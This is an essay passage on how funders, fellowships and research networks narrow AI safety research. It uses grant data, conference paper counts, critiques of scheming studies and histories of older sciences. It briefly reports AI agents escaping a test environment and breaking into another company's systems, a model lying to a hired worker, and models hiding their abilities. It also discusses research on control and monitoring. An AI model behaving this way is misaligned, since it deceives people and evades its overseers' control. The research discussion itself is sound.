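Published scoring rules would help applicants. The former director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that has since closed, used to run grant competitions for homelessness services, where applicants could see in advance how many points each result would earn. AI safety funders rejected his group with short letters that contained no scores. One grantmaker defended the lack of fixed targets by saying that applicants would chase the points, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with politicians'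 staff. A crude rule does carry that risk, but funders could publish their criteria and still allow exceptions.

### Narrowing without a filter on people

Funders can narrow the range of topics studied even if anyone may apply and every applicant is equally able. Suppose 50 researchers propose work on topic A and 50 on topic B, and a funder supports 60% of the proposals on A and 20% of those on B. It funds 30 projects on A and 10 on B, so B gets a quarter of the grants despite making up half of the proposals. If half of the 40 people rejected on B then switch to A, the next round has 70 applicants for A and 30 for B. At the same rates, B gets 6 of 48 grants, or 12.5%. Someone who looked only at the second round of applications might conclude that few researchers cared about B.

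The way a funder combines its judges' scores can narrow research even when no judge prefers one topic to another. The Long-Term Future Fund has described a system in which its managers score a proposal from −5 to +5 and fund it if the average is above a threshold, which was then 2.9. Under this system, a proposal with three scores of 3 is funded, while one with scores of 5, 5 and −2 averages 2.7 and is rejected, although two managers strongly support it. New research agendas seem especially likely to divide opinion. A fund can avoid the problem by letting each judge spend part of the budget alone, as some of Manifund's judges do.

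Coefficient's 2025 call for technical research was fairly broad, listing 21 areas that included interpretability, conceptual work, theory and experiments on misbehaving models. Its funding was more concentrated, with three grants making up about a quarter of its AI giving for the year. Redwood Research received $36.6 million for work on AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a model that is trying to cause it, and on models that only pretend to share their developers' aims. Both subjects were on the list. MATS received nearly $40 million and BlueDot $25.6 million, according to *if you want us to win; choose advocacy instead*, a forum post on AI safety donations.

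The grants to MATS and BlueDot were for training people, so they had no research topic. MATS's advisers and mentors will decide what much of that money pays for. Comparing calls with grants therefore misses many of the decisions about topics, which other gatekeepers make later. It also understates how much a single early grant can lead to. In 2019, Coefficient first supported the student side project that became MATS, with $250,000. The 2025 grant was about 160 times as large.

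A funder has more influence over topics when it seeks out projects than when it runs an open call, because it chooses the question before anyone applies. Muehlhauser listed projects that Coefficient wanted someone to start, including a scorecard for AI companies and better ways to monitor models' written reasoning. Berger recognised the danger of treating grant recipients "almost like subcontractors" and wanted his staff to stay open to recipients' ideas.

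Company grants are often narrower. Anthropic set aside $5 million for outside researchers to build tests of how AI affects users' wellbeing. The researchers can work independently, but Anthropic chose the subject. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) names several subjects, such as training models to be better at cyber defence than attack, and invites proposals on others.

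These examples show that funders' priorities can narrow research on their own, without any change in who enters the field. Measuring how much narrowing has happened would require a list of the proposals funders rejected as well as those they funded.

### Research and advocacy

The former director of the Center for AI Policy thinks that funders favour research over advocacy because researchers run the grant teams, and grantmakers understand and trust work that resembles their own. In 2025 he examined the careers of staff at five funders. Counting people with mixed experience as fractions, he found the equivalent of 19 researchers and 5 political experts.

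His count could equally well reflect the make-up of the field. He estimated that American AI governance had three researchers for every advocate, so funders hiring 24 people at random from the field would have ended up with about 18 researchers and 6 advocates, which is almost what he found. Grant teams may lean towards research because the field does, or the field may lean that way because of earlier grants. He also had a personal stake, since the funders he criticised had refused to support his group.

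American tax law also discourages donations to lobbying groups. Ordinary charities may do only limited lobbying, and donors to groups that lobby freely get no tax deduction. In the forum post's example, a donor with an income of $5 million saves about $341,000 in federal tax by giving $1 million to a charity and nothing by giving it to a lobbying group. Many foundations also avoid lobbying groups because of legal restrictions or fear for their reputations.

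The post's count of Coefficient's policy grants was too low. Its author found three by searching a list of 158 grants for the word "policy", and a reader pointed out five more of over $1 million each for governance or related work. The contrast is clearer in lobbying, where the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm spent $310,000 in 2025 and eleven large technology companies spent more than $105 million. But money for advocacy is growing. In 2026, Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards.

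A funder could test for bias by asking former political staff and former researchers to score the same proposals independently. If the researchers consistently scored advocacy proposals lower than the political staff did, hiring different grantmakers would probably change what the funder supports.

### Computing and access to models

Researchers need money for computing to run experiments on AI models, but not to study the theory of goal-directed systems. Retraining a large model, for example, requires renting specialised chips. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the $8,000 a month that MATS gives each fellow would keep three or four chips running continuously. Joseph could not pay for that from his salary, so without a grant he would have to study small models, use a company's finished product sparingly or work on theory.

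Grants can cover part of this cost. Thinking Machines Lab offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety research on models whose weights (internal numerical settings) are public. Outsiders can study such a model's internal activity, retrain it, or train it to behave badly to see whether a test detects the behavior. Universities and nonprofits can do the same work as far as their budgets allow.

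Money alone doesn't get a researcher access to a company's unreleased models, training records or internal systems. She needs saved versions from different stages of training to find out when a particular frontier model learned to deceive its testers, and the weights to examine what happens inside the model when it does so. She needs the company's logs to check whether its monitors catch AI agents that misbehave on its network. She can study all three questions on an open model, but she can't confirm that the answers hold for the closed one.

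AI companies decide which outside researchers get internal access. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then invited Redwood Research and METR to investigate. One Redwood researcher and two from METR spent six days at OpenAI's offices, TNW reported. In November, OpenAI began longer assessments of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring by METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors work on OpenAI's premises, and the company's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out their rules on conflicts of interest and publication.

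This lets a few outside groups study questions that only employees could study before. It does little for newcomers, because a company has good reason to admit only organisations it already trusts. Grants and access also reinforce each other. Redwood had received its $36.6 million from Coefficient eight months before OpenAI brought it in, and this kind of experience should make it easier to raise money for the next investigation.

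### What AI company shares could change

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. TechCrunch estimated that the company's charitable fund, its employees' pledges and its promise to match those pledges were together worth about $156 billion. Canelakes (2026) pointed out in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that this figure fell by $12 billion within days as the share price dropped. The estimate excludes the seven founders' pledge to give away 80% of their shares, which was worth another $112 billion at the initial price but is not legally binding.

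Little of this money can reach researchers soon. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Some employees will first put their shares into donor-advised funds, accounts with no deadline for passing money on to charities. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, warned in AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard".

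Much of the money may also go to other causes. Anthropic has suggested that its fund could make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people, such as workers harmed by AI. It has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying. The OpenAI Foundation has a programme for reducing AI's risks, but in 2026 it also announced more than $125 million for health data (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

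Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe has estimated that the new wealth from Anthropic and OpenAI could produce about $37 billion in donations a year. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would nearly equal what Coefficient gave the field in 2025. But if total funding reached $5 billion a year and there were still only 50 grantmakers, each would have to place $100 million on average, giving them even more reason to choose large, familiar organisations over unknown individuals.

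The new money would also tie funding for outside scrutiny of AI companies to those companies' success. TNW notes that a fall in AI share prices would shrink the budget for checking AI systems. Donors who own a company's shares might hesitate to fund research that argues the company should stop building more powerful models, although some employees worry enough about AI to fund such research. Coefficient's main donors, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit in 2025 to avoid profiting from them personally.

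Thousands of newly rich employees could give the field the variety of funders it lacks. As individuals, they can support lobbying groups and strange research agendas that a large foundation would avoid. But most have no time to investigate grants and will probably ask for advice. Coefficient already advises dozens of other AI safety funders, and Longview's main business is advising large donors. If the new donors follow the same few advisers, the field will gain hardly any independent opinions about what to fund, despite having many more funders.

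## Publication records and studies of the research community

Unlike grant lists, published papers show what research has been finished. In 2026 a team with a small grant from BlueDot classified every paper accepted since 2019 by three large machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The team used a language model to sort 55,794 papers by title and abstract into four classes: AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The model placed 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, in the safety class and assigned each one of 17 topics.

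The number of safety papers grew from 9 in 2019 to 101 in 2023 and 999 in 2026. Their share of all accepted papers rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. The full 2026 total will be higher because the count leaves out that year's NeurIPS.

Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Alignment training has 457. Another 298 papers deal with adversarial robustness, the ability to withstand inputs designed to fool a model, and 286 with red-teaming, in which researchers attack a model to find its weaknesses. These four topics hold 73% of the papers. The effective number of topics expresses the concentration in a single figure:

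*N* = 1/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*₁₇²),

where each *s* is one topic's share of the papers. The sum in brackets is the chance that two papers picked at random have the same topic. With 17 topics of equal size it would be 1/17, so *N* would be 17. Here it is about 0.164, which makes *N* about 6.1. The papers are therefore about as varied as they would be with six equally popular topics.

This figure depends on how the team defined its topics. *N* would be 5.1 if the team had combined adversarial robustness and red-teaming, and 8.1 if it had split interpretability into two equal topics. The measure is more useful for comparing years or groups of authors under the same list of topics.

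### Authors outside the safety organisations

The team also checked affiliations and acknowledgements against a list of safety organisations, fellowships and funders. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers had a connection to one of them. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text the team could retrieve (16%) had one. The number of connected papers grew thirtyfold, but the number of papers without a connection grew much faster. The search missed an estimated tenth of affiliations, and correcting for this would raise the 2026 share to about 17.5%. Adding any safety groups missing from the list would raise it further.

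A doctoral student in computer science can therefore publish a safety paper at a major conference without a fellowship or a grant from the usual funders. Doctoral programmes have their own entry requirements, but these differ from the ones that Joseph, the programmer in Kampala, faces when he applies to MATS.

Researchers without these connections also concentrate on a few topics. About 600 papers from all years had a tracked connection. Even if all of them were on the four largest topics, 1,098 of the other 1,728 papers (64%) would be too, and the true share is probably higher. Barriers at fellowships and safety nonprofits cannot directly explain this part of the concentration, because these researchers apparently did not come through either. The barriers could still contribute indirectly if academics take up topics that the safety organisations made popular.

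Conference papers are also a poor record of what the safety organisations do. Only 9 of the 2,328 papers are about AI control, although control is a main subject of Redwood Research, one of the field's best-funded nonprofits. Five are about model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study the misbehaviour. Much of this work appears in preprints, company reports, workshops and blog posts. The falling share of connected papers may therefore partly reflect where people publish.

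Some researchers have little interest in conferences. Transformer reports that when David Krueger asked safety researchers outside academia why they didn't publish in the usual places, one common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Others did not know how to write machine learning papers or were too busy. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, objected that even the fastest conferences take about three months.

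### Harms, methods and race

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), a larger study of the same literature, found different results. It used language models to classify 69,290 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, three of them devoted to ethics and society, and identified 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers in 2025. The table compares the study's topics with those in the count of three conferences.

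| Topic | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 (Silva) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 (28%) | 761 (35%) |
| Alignment training | 457 (20%) | 398 (18%) |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 (13%) | 127 (6%) |
| Red-teaming | 286 (12%) | 422 (19%) |
| Safeguards | 199 (9%) | 124 (6%) |
| Scalable oversight | 164 (7%) | 113 (5%) |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 55 (2%) | 11 (0.5%) |
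| Scheming and deception | 34 (1%) | 14 (0.6%) |
| Agent foundations | 27 (1%) | 37 (2%) |
| Control | 9 (0.4%) | 2 (0.1%) |

The effective number of topics in Silva's data is 4.9, out of 19. The two counts also show different trends for interpretability. In the count of three conferences, adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. In Silva's count, interpretability and related work fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. One likely reason is that Silva classes the robustness of narrow image-recognition models as reliability, which removes many older robustness papers. The two counts therefore support different answers to whether interpretability has crowded out other safety work.

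Silva's figures do not show an overall fall in the variety of topics. Across the study's seven broad topic groups, the effective number was about 2.7 in 2020 and 4.1 for the whole period, which mostly reflects 2024 and 2025, when 85% of the papers were published. The 2020 figure is unstable because it rests on only 34 papers. Agent foundations fell from 18% of safety papers to 0.6%, but the number of papers on it changed little, from 6 to about 8, while the rest of the field grew.

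Safety papers are more uniform in their methods than in their topics. Of these papers, 94% rely on automated measurements, about 1% study people, and fewer than 1% draw on systems in actual use. About 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety papers mention race, six of them only as an attribute in a dataset, and none names Black communities.

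Silva explains the gap with the work of the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who argued that modern Western thought treats the wealthy white man as if he represented all of humanity. On this view, people in AI safety call a harm catastrophic if it would affect wealthy white men, and call it bias if it affects others. The evidence for the gap is stronger than the evidence for this cause. Part of the gap results from the sorting rules, which put research on social bias in the ethics class unless a paper treats it mainly as a frontier safety problem.

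To get around this difficulty, Silva also looked at the words authors used, regardless of how their papers were classified. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only 3 described the racial harm in the language of safety, and more than half appeared at the three ethics conferences, which published 2.5% of all the papers. Several found that tools safety researchers rely on, such as filters for toxic language, treat speakers of African American English unfairly, but still presented this as an ethics problem.

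The study did not record who the authors were or how they entered research. So it cannot show that keeping Black researchers out of AI safety caused the gap, though the NIH data on applicants' topics make that plausible.

The result would be very different under the broad definition of AI safety that Harding and Kirk-Giannini favour. If all of Silva's ethics papers counted as safety, two-thirds of the enlarged field would be work on topics such as fairness, privacy and misinformation. Interpretability would fall from 35% of papers to 12%, and 55% of abstracts would mention harm to people.

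### The divide between safety and ethics

The separation between the two fields may be a sign of closed networks. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, tested this by studying who writes papers with whom. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, kept those that matched lists of safety or ethics keywords, and used a language model to remove irrelevant ones, which left 6,442. They drew a network linking coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper.

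Roytburg and Miller report that 83% of the links connect authors of the same kind. This figure exaggerates the separation between safety and ethics, because the labels come from the same papers as the links. An author is "pure safety" only if none of their papers matched an ethics keyword, and "pure ethics" only if none matched a safety keyword. A pure safety author and a pure ethics author can never have written a paper together, since that paper would have had to match both lists or neither. Roytburg and Miller compared their result with networks in which they had shuffled the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the connection between labels and papers, so it cannot correct for the exaggeration. Of the authors in the network, 51% had used both vocabularies.

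Their other measurements suggest a real but smaller gap. If each shared paper counts as one step between authors, 16.9% of pairs of a safety author and an ethics author are connected within five steps, compared with 21.5% when the labels are random. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest routes between the two groups. With random labels the figure is 53%, so most of this dependence on a few people reflects how prolific authors connect any such network.

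The two classifications also define safety differently. Silva matched 4,317 papers across both studies. Of the 1,882 that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, Silva's method put only 27% in that class and moved 31% to reliability, 32% to general machine learning and 10% to ethics. Roytburg and Miller's lists include robustness, uncertainty and formal verification, which many academics study without any interest in catastrophe. The divide they measured is therefore partly one between engineers and social scientists, and would exist even without AI safety fellowships.

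*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) found little engagement between AI ethics and AI safety research. It covers 1,775 papers from two ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, many of them from 35 safety groups and individual researchers. Its safety sample is closer to the community described in earlier sections, and unlike the conference counts, its collection includes preprints. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. The study classed 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, while 59 tried to connect the fields critically and 32 attacked the other field.

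Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scoring gives the lowest mark to any paper that never mentions the other field. Most papers in any specialised subject would get that mark if they were scored on their engagement with a neighbouring subject. Without a comparison, such as how often papers on computer vision discuss linguistics, we cannot tell whether 95.4% is unusual. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that researchers in both fields worry about opaque models, irreproducible results and weak governance, so papers that never mention the other field may still address the same questions.

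### Employers and research with people

Comparing companies with universities gives some idea of how much employers shape research topics. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classified 1,178 as safety and reliability research, including work on systems already in use. Companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. By the end of the period, only university researchers were still studying ethics and bias.

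Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, since a company may not want to publicise harm from its own products. That fits the former OpenAI employee's account of the company's publication reviews. But universities also neglected most of the areas that worried Strauss and colleagues. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with subjects such as medical and financial uses, misinformation, persuasion, invented facts and copyright. Academics have no product to protect, so something else must explain much of the shared neglect. One possible cause, which Strauss and colleagues also raise, is that outsiders cannot get records of how people use the systems.

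Their conclusion also depends on a broad definition of safety. If safety research covers only misalignment and catastrophic misuse, a shortage of papers on copyright is not a gap in the field.

*Studying People to Study AI* gives more direct evidence about obstacles. It reports a survey on what stopped people from doing studies with human participants, along with long interviews with 17 specialists. Respondents mostly agreed that such studies were valuable. The main obstacles were a lack of time, money and access to participants, and some people also described resistance from mentors and institutions. Testing a model against an existing set of questions can take an afternoon, while an experiment with several hundred people needs recruitment, payment and usually ethical approval.

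Technical researchers valued research involving people less than their colleagues did, and collaborated less often with other disciplines. A field that admits mainly programmers and physicists will probably do fewer studies involving people, even when money is available. The survey cannot show how much discipline shapes these preferences, because people may choose a discipline that suits the methods they already like. Those who agreed to an interview were also likely to already be interested in the subject.

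### Close studies of the community

Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how people in AI safety come to share assumptions, which counts of papers cannot show. They call AI safety an "epistemic community", meaning a group with common values and ways of producing knowledge. They examined four places where these develop: web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions. In their account, recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. A student who comes for career advice learns which risks matter most, then writes forum posts or papers that help persuade the next student.

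If this is right, it is hard to tell why newcomers share the field's views. Gatekeepers may have selected people who already held them, or newcomers may have learned them while joining. Only selection would be an effect of entry barriers. Ahmed and colleagues describe the community from its own writings and activities, without a comparison group of people who left or never joined, so their study cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

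Transformer reports that METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder had worked at OpenAI and later took a senior post at the American government's centre for AI standards. METR hired former staff of Coefficient Giving, Longview and 80,000 Hours. Transformer also reports that researchers, funders and company employees in the Bay Area are often friends, housemates or partners. Its sources thought people generally handled these ties in good faith, and the article notes that academics also tend to marry one another.

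One of its examples links people's contacts to which ideas circulate. To join the AI Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of LessWrong, a writer must earn the trust of existing members, typically by posting a lot of good work on LessWrong. A job in alignment research is not enough. Joseph could do this from Kampala, since anyone can post on LessWrong. But he would have to write for that audience in his spare time before he could join the smaller forum, and a professor with an unfamiliar approach might not make that effort.

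Distance from academic research can also waste effort. Specialists in natural language processing complained to Transformer that new interpretability researchers ignored their conferences and so reinvented existing methods. Counting papers by topic would not reveal this duplication, because a paper that rediscovers a method looks like any other new paper.

### Research on scheming

The strongest claim that a close-knit community has distorted its research concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares studies of scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and reportedly signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Researchers who had raised apes almost as their own children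 collected such anecdotes but seldom asked how often these events would occur by chance.

The psychologist Herbert Terrace hoped for the same success with his chimpanzee, Nim. He recorded every session and counted the signs. The recordings showed that trainers were prompting Nim without realising it, and that Nim's longest "sentence", of 16 signs, was a repetitive demand for an orange. Funding for the research collapsed after Terrace published his findings.

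Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in work on scheming. In one well-known study, researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to certain questions and then reported that it could hide its abilities. The result is also consistent with the model simply following instructions. In a widely repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit and lied to him, but a researcher had suggested the website and done the browsing. Many experiments also use dramatic stories in which two instructions conflict. Summerfield and colleagues suggest repeating such tests with a harmless story, such as one with conflicting instructions about which dessert to recommend.

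They connect these faults to the people involved, writing that most of the papers come from "a small set of overlapping authors" in a close community that expects very powerful AI soon, which creates a risk of groupthink. They give no figures for the overlap, and any new subject starts with few authors. They also don't show that papers by outsiders have better controls.

The critics' position also complicates the argument, because they all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute, one of the field's largest employers. The community therefore contained people able and willing to criticise its research. Terrace was also an insider, and he changed his mind because of better records. His case suggests that a field may gain more from stricter methods than from new members, at least when counting can settle the question.

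In reply to the critique, one researcher argued that control conditions matter less in red-teaming, because a single failure disproves a claim that a model always behaves well. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) accepts that many experiments were artificial and lacked hypotheses, but concludes that they still point to dangerous behaviour, and recommends collecting incidents from actual use. Events since the critique have made it harder to dismiss the worry as a product of staged scenarios. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without being given a blackmail story to act out.

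Scheming and deception are also more prominent than their share of published research would suggest. They are the subject of 34 of the 2,328 papers at the three conferences, or about 1.5%. If groupthink has drawn people to the topic, the effect must be mostly in work that is never presented at conferences.

### Why interpretability became popular

Interpretability is a better case for studying what makes a topic grow, because it is large on every measure. It dominates McAleese's staff estimates, and the three conferences accepted 24 times as many papers on it as on agent foundations. Shared networks, funders' preferences and good results could each explain its size.

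The people who shape mechanistic interpretability know one another. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), who set out an agenda for the field in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, several smaller nonprofits, MATS, Harvard and MIT, among others. At least five of them had been among MATS's 23 mentors in winter 2023–24. A fellow mentored by one of those five gained both a research topic and an introduction to its leading figures.

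That network did not prevent criticism. Sharkey's group asked whether its own methods find the real causes of a model's behaviour or only statistical patterns. *Position* (2026), a paper on the need for stronger evidence in research on misaligned models, cites work showing that these methods can produce explanations even for random neural networks, which have nothing meaningful to explain.

Dan Hendrycks prefers funding as the explanation for interpretability's size, as his remark about Anthropic's leaders and allied grantmakers shows. The conference data limit how much of that size direct grants can explain. Coefficient received thanks in 120 safety papers, far more than the Long-Term Future Fund (10) or the Future of Life Institute (8). Even if all 120 were on interpretability, more than 80% of the interpretability papers would include no thanks to Coefficient. This count understates its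 influence, because authors at a nonprofit or in a fellowship may not name the donor who funds their salary. It also leaves out companies, which pay their own researchers.

Results have not settled the matter either. In March 2025, Google DeepMind researchers gave lower priority to sparse autoencoders, a method that tries to break a model's internal activity into simpler, recognisable features. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for more interpretability research and hoped for something like a brain scan for AI within five to ten years. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) use this contrast to argue that the approach has failed despite years of effort. But the two companies could read much the same evidence and still set different priorities. Besides catching dangerous models, Amodei thought interpretability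 could help where the law requires an explanation of a decision, and could reveal what biological models have learned about DNA and proteins.

Practical advantages probably also drew people to interpretability. Researchers can study the internals of a small open model without a company's permission or a large computing budget, and can often get a result within a ten-week fellowship. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe made a related point about academics in a 2024 paper quoted by Transformer: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." One safety researcher thought that so many people chose interpretability mainly because they saw no equally promising alternative, and asked advocates of other subjects to make a clearer case.

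If this is right, barriers may have favoured interpretability. People without access to frontier models had to pick a subject they could study without it, and interpretability was one of the few that offered quick experiments. Nobody has tested this. If it is true, interpretability should be more common among newcomers and independent researchers than among people with company access, though employers' preferences could hide the difference.

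A gatekeeper can also steer research away from a subject that applicants favor, as MATS planned to do by reducing interpretability's share of its research. By one reader's count, the share of mentors working on interpretability fell from about 8 of 23 (35%) to 11 of 39 (28%). MATS was correcting a preference that applicants already had, but they may have acquired it from courses and forums run by the same community.

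A critic who worked in AI policy thought the correction was too small. He argued that MATS chose both its mentors and its fellows, so it could not treat their interests as independent of its own choices. He pointed out that ERA planned to have two-thirds of its fellows work on governance. MATS answered that it had looked for governance mentors and found few. The two programmes recruited from overlapping groups but ended up with very different topics, which suggests that organisers' choices strongly influence what fellows study. But applicants also choose between programmes, and those who care about governance may have gone to ERA.

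The evidence points more to a mixture of networks, practical convenience and company decisions than to a simple effect of who could afford to enter. Direct philanthropic funding looks less important for conference papers than Hendrycks's remark implies, and more important for fellowships, where funders pay for nearly every place.

### From topics to entry barriers

The paper counts do not record whether an author had savings, needed a visa or knew someone in the field. They can show that a topic is rare, but not that anyone who wanted to study it was turned away. The co-authorship data are slightly more informative about entry barriers because they concern contacts between researchers, but people with the same interests would write papers together even in a field with no barriers.

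The survey about human participants does connect an obstacle to a kind of research, because lack of money and access leads people already in the field to choose other methods. That would narrow research even if everyone could enter the field, and a programme could address it with research budgets alone. The survey's finding about disciplines is more relevant to admission, because a fellowship that tests every applicant's coding will admit fewer people trained to run interviews or experiments with people.

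The Alignment Forum's membership rule is the clearest case here of a network requirement that affects which ideas people see. Its effect could be small, since rejected ideas remain visible on LessWrong. To measure it, someone could compare the topics of members' posts with those of equally well-rated posts by non-members.

A researcher could use the public conference data for a better study of entry by identifying how each author entered the field and comparing the topics of people who came through fellowships with those of people who did not. Even MATS, which led more of the papers than any other organisation, led only 48, so the comparison could reliably detect only a large difference, such as interpretability making up 47% of MATS papers and 28% of the rest. It would also reflect the mentors' choices as much as the fellows'. A study of entry barriers would have to examine the papers fellows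 write later, once they can choose their own subjects.

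## Histories of other young sciences

AI safety research is too young for anyone to know what today's fellows will study over a whole career, but historians and sociologists can follow older fields for much longer. Four cases are useful because people entered each field in a way that also exists in AI safety: through a short course taught by its leaders, a dominant funder, a few favoured institutions or a standard test.

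### The phage group

Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. One phage can produce about 200 more in half an hour, so a few biologists of the 1940s hoped to learn from phages how genes copy themselves. Max Delbrück, a German physicist who had come to the United States on a Rockefeller Foundation fellowship, met the Italian refugee Salvador Luria at the end of 1940. The National Academy of Sciences' *Vanderbilt University and the Phage Group* (1993) quotes Luria's later remark that they were "probably the only two people interested in phage" as a way to study this copying.

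In July 1945 Delbrück began teaching a three-week summer course at Cold Spring Harbor, a laboratory on Long Island. The course notice, reprinted in the laboratory's annual report, *CSHL AR 1945* (1945), required applicants to take a test on multiplying and dividing large numbers, basic calculus and exponential functions, but did not require any training in biology. The laboratory collected $120 in summer tuition that year, so Delbrück's six students paid at most $20 each on average.

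Contacts still helped people get into the course. The laboratory mailed the notice to "interested persons", so a stranger was unlikely to hear about the course. One of the six students was a professor who joined the laboratory's board of directors during the second week. A few years later the physicist Leo Szilard, who had taken the course himself, recommended it to an eighteen-year-old, Karl Gordon Lark. Lark (2015) recalled asking the laboratory for work to cover his tuition and being told there was none. The course's new teacher then took him on to wash dishes, which Lark attributed to Szilard's recommendation. An equally poor student who had never met Szilard might have been turned away.

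The course ran for 26 years and taught more than 400 people. At least 30 of the first 130 or so became recognised phage researchers or bacterial geneticists, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Cold Spring Harbor and the Phage and Phycomyces Courses* (1993). Many were presumably already interested in the field, so the course may have changed fewer careers than this figure suggests. It also spread the group's way of working. In *Blue Skies and Bench Space*, a book about cancer research at a London institute, Kathleen Weston traces nearly all American molecular biologists, through their teachers, to Delbrück, Luria or their colleague Alfred Hershey.

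Delbrück deliberately narrowed the research. Until 1944 most researchers used phages and bacteria they had isolated themselves, so they could hardly compare results. He persuaded them to concentrate on seven phages, T1 to T7, and a single strain of bacteria. A drawback of standard methods was evident at the first course, where Phyllis Margaretten, a graduate student, tried to study a new phage from a faecal sample. It grew poorly under the usual conditions, and by the end of the summer she had learned little about it. She noted in her report that researchers were likely to throw out "difficult" viruses early, which could explain why the familiar ones were so easy to handle.

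The group also set aside lysogeny, in which a phage lies dormant inside a bacterium and passes to its descendants. The historian William Summers thinks the group ignored lysogeny because it interfered with their agenda, according to a review of his book (Arun 2024, *William C. Summers, The American Phage Group*). The seven phages the group had agreed to study do not go dormant, so researchers who kept to them would never have seen lysogeny. André Lwoff took up the subject in Paris around 1949 and showed that ultraviolet light could reactivate dormant phages. Lysogeny soon became central to the study of how genes switch on and off.

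In *The development of a scientific specialty*, the sociologist Nicholas Mullins (1972) used the phage group to explain how a small network becomes an established specialty. Harvey (2012) summarizes Mullins's four stages in *Social Research Glossary*. First, a few scientists start to see a problem in the same new way, perhaps without knowing one another. They then begin to talk and work in pairs and trios. Next, a cluster forms around a few leaders and their students, usually at one or a few institutions. Finally, the cluster becomes a specialty once it has a regular way to train and recruit people.

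The phage group went through these stages quickly. Eight people came to its first meeting in 1947, and 272 scientists attended Cold Spring Harbor's 1953 symposium on viruses, where phages were the main subject (Cobb, 2013). In Mullins's scheme, AI safety's training, with fellowships every few months, is typical of a specialty, but its hiring still happens through acquaintances, as in a cluster. Harvey objects that Mullins supported his general model with only a few unsystematic examples and never examined how some groups get money and others do not.

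### Molecular biology and the Rockefeller Foundation

Before 1928 the Rockefeller charities mostly paid for university buildings and endowments and let the universities decide what to study. In 1928 they merged most of their work into one foundation. Kohler explains in *A Policy for the Advancement of Science* that this foundation instead favoured research over teaching, individuals over institutions, and projects agreed in advance over research that the recipient chose later.

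Whoever ran the natural sciences division therefore had great influence. Herman Spoehr, a plant physiologist, wanted to fund the basic science behind farming and forestry, but he resigned within a year. The foundation's president, Max Mason, eventually replaced him with Warren Weaver, a former colleague from the University of Wisconsin, and that connection helped Weaver get the job. Weaver was trained in mathematics and physics and believed that the future of physics lay in its application to biology, and this background helped shape the division's agenda. Kohler, in *The Management of Science*, concludes that the choice of fields largely reflected Weaver's preferences and his reading of current science.

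Weaver's typical grant was about $6,700 a year for three years. It usually paid for physical scientists and biologists to apply a new technique together, such as using radioactive isotopes to follow substances through the body. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, 16 of them in biochemistry and biophysics. That year the trustees also ended unrestricted grants to universities and all grants to institutions they considered scientifically backward. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, Weaver gave the programme several names before settling on "molecular biology" in 1938.

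Under this policy, most of the grants in biochemistry and biophysics went to outsiders such as physicists, chemists and mathematicians, and the older leaders of American biochemistry were conspicuously absent from Weaver's list. A funder can thus bring a wider range of people into a field while narrowing the methods they use.

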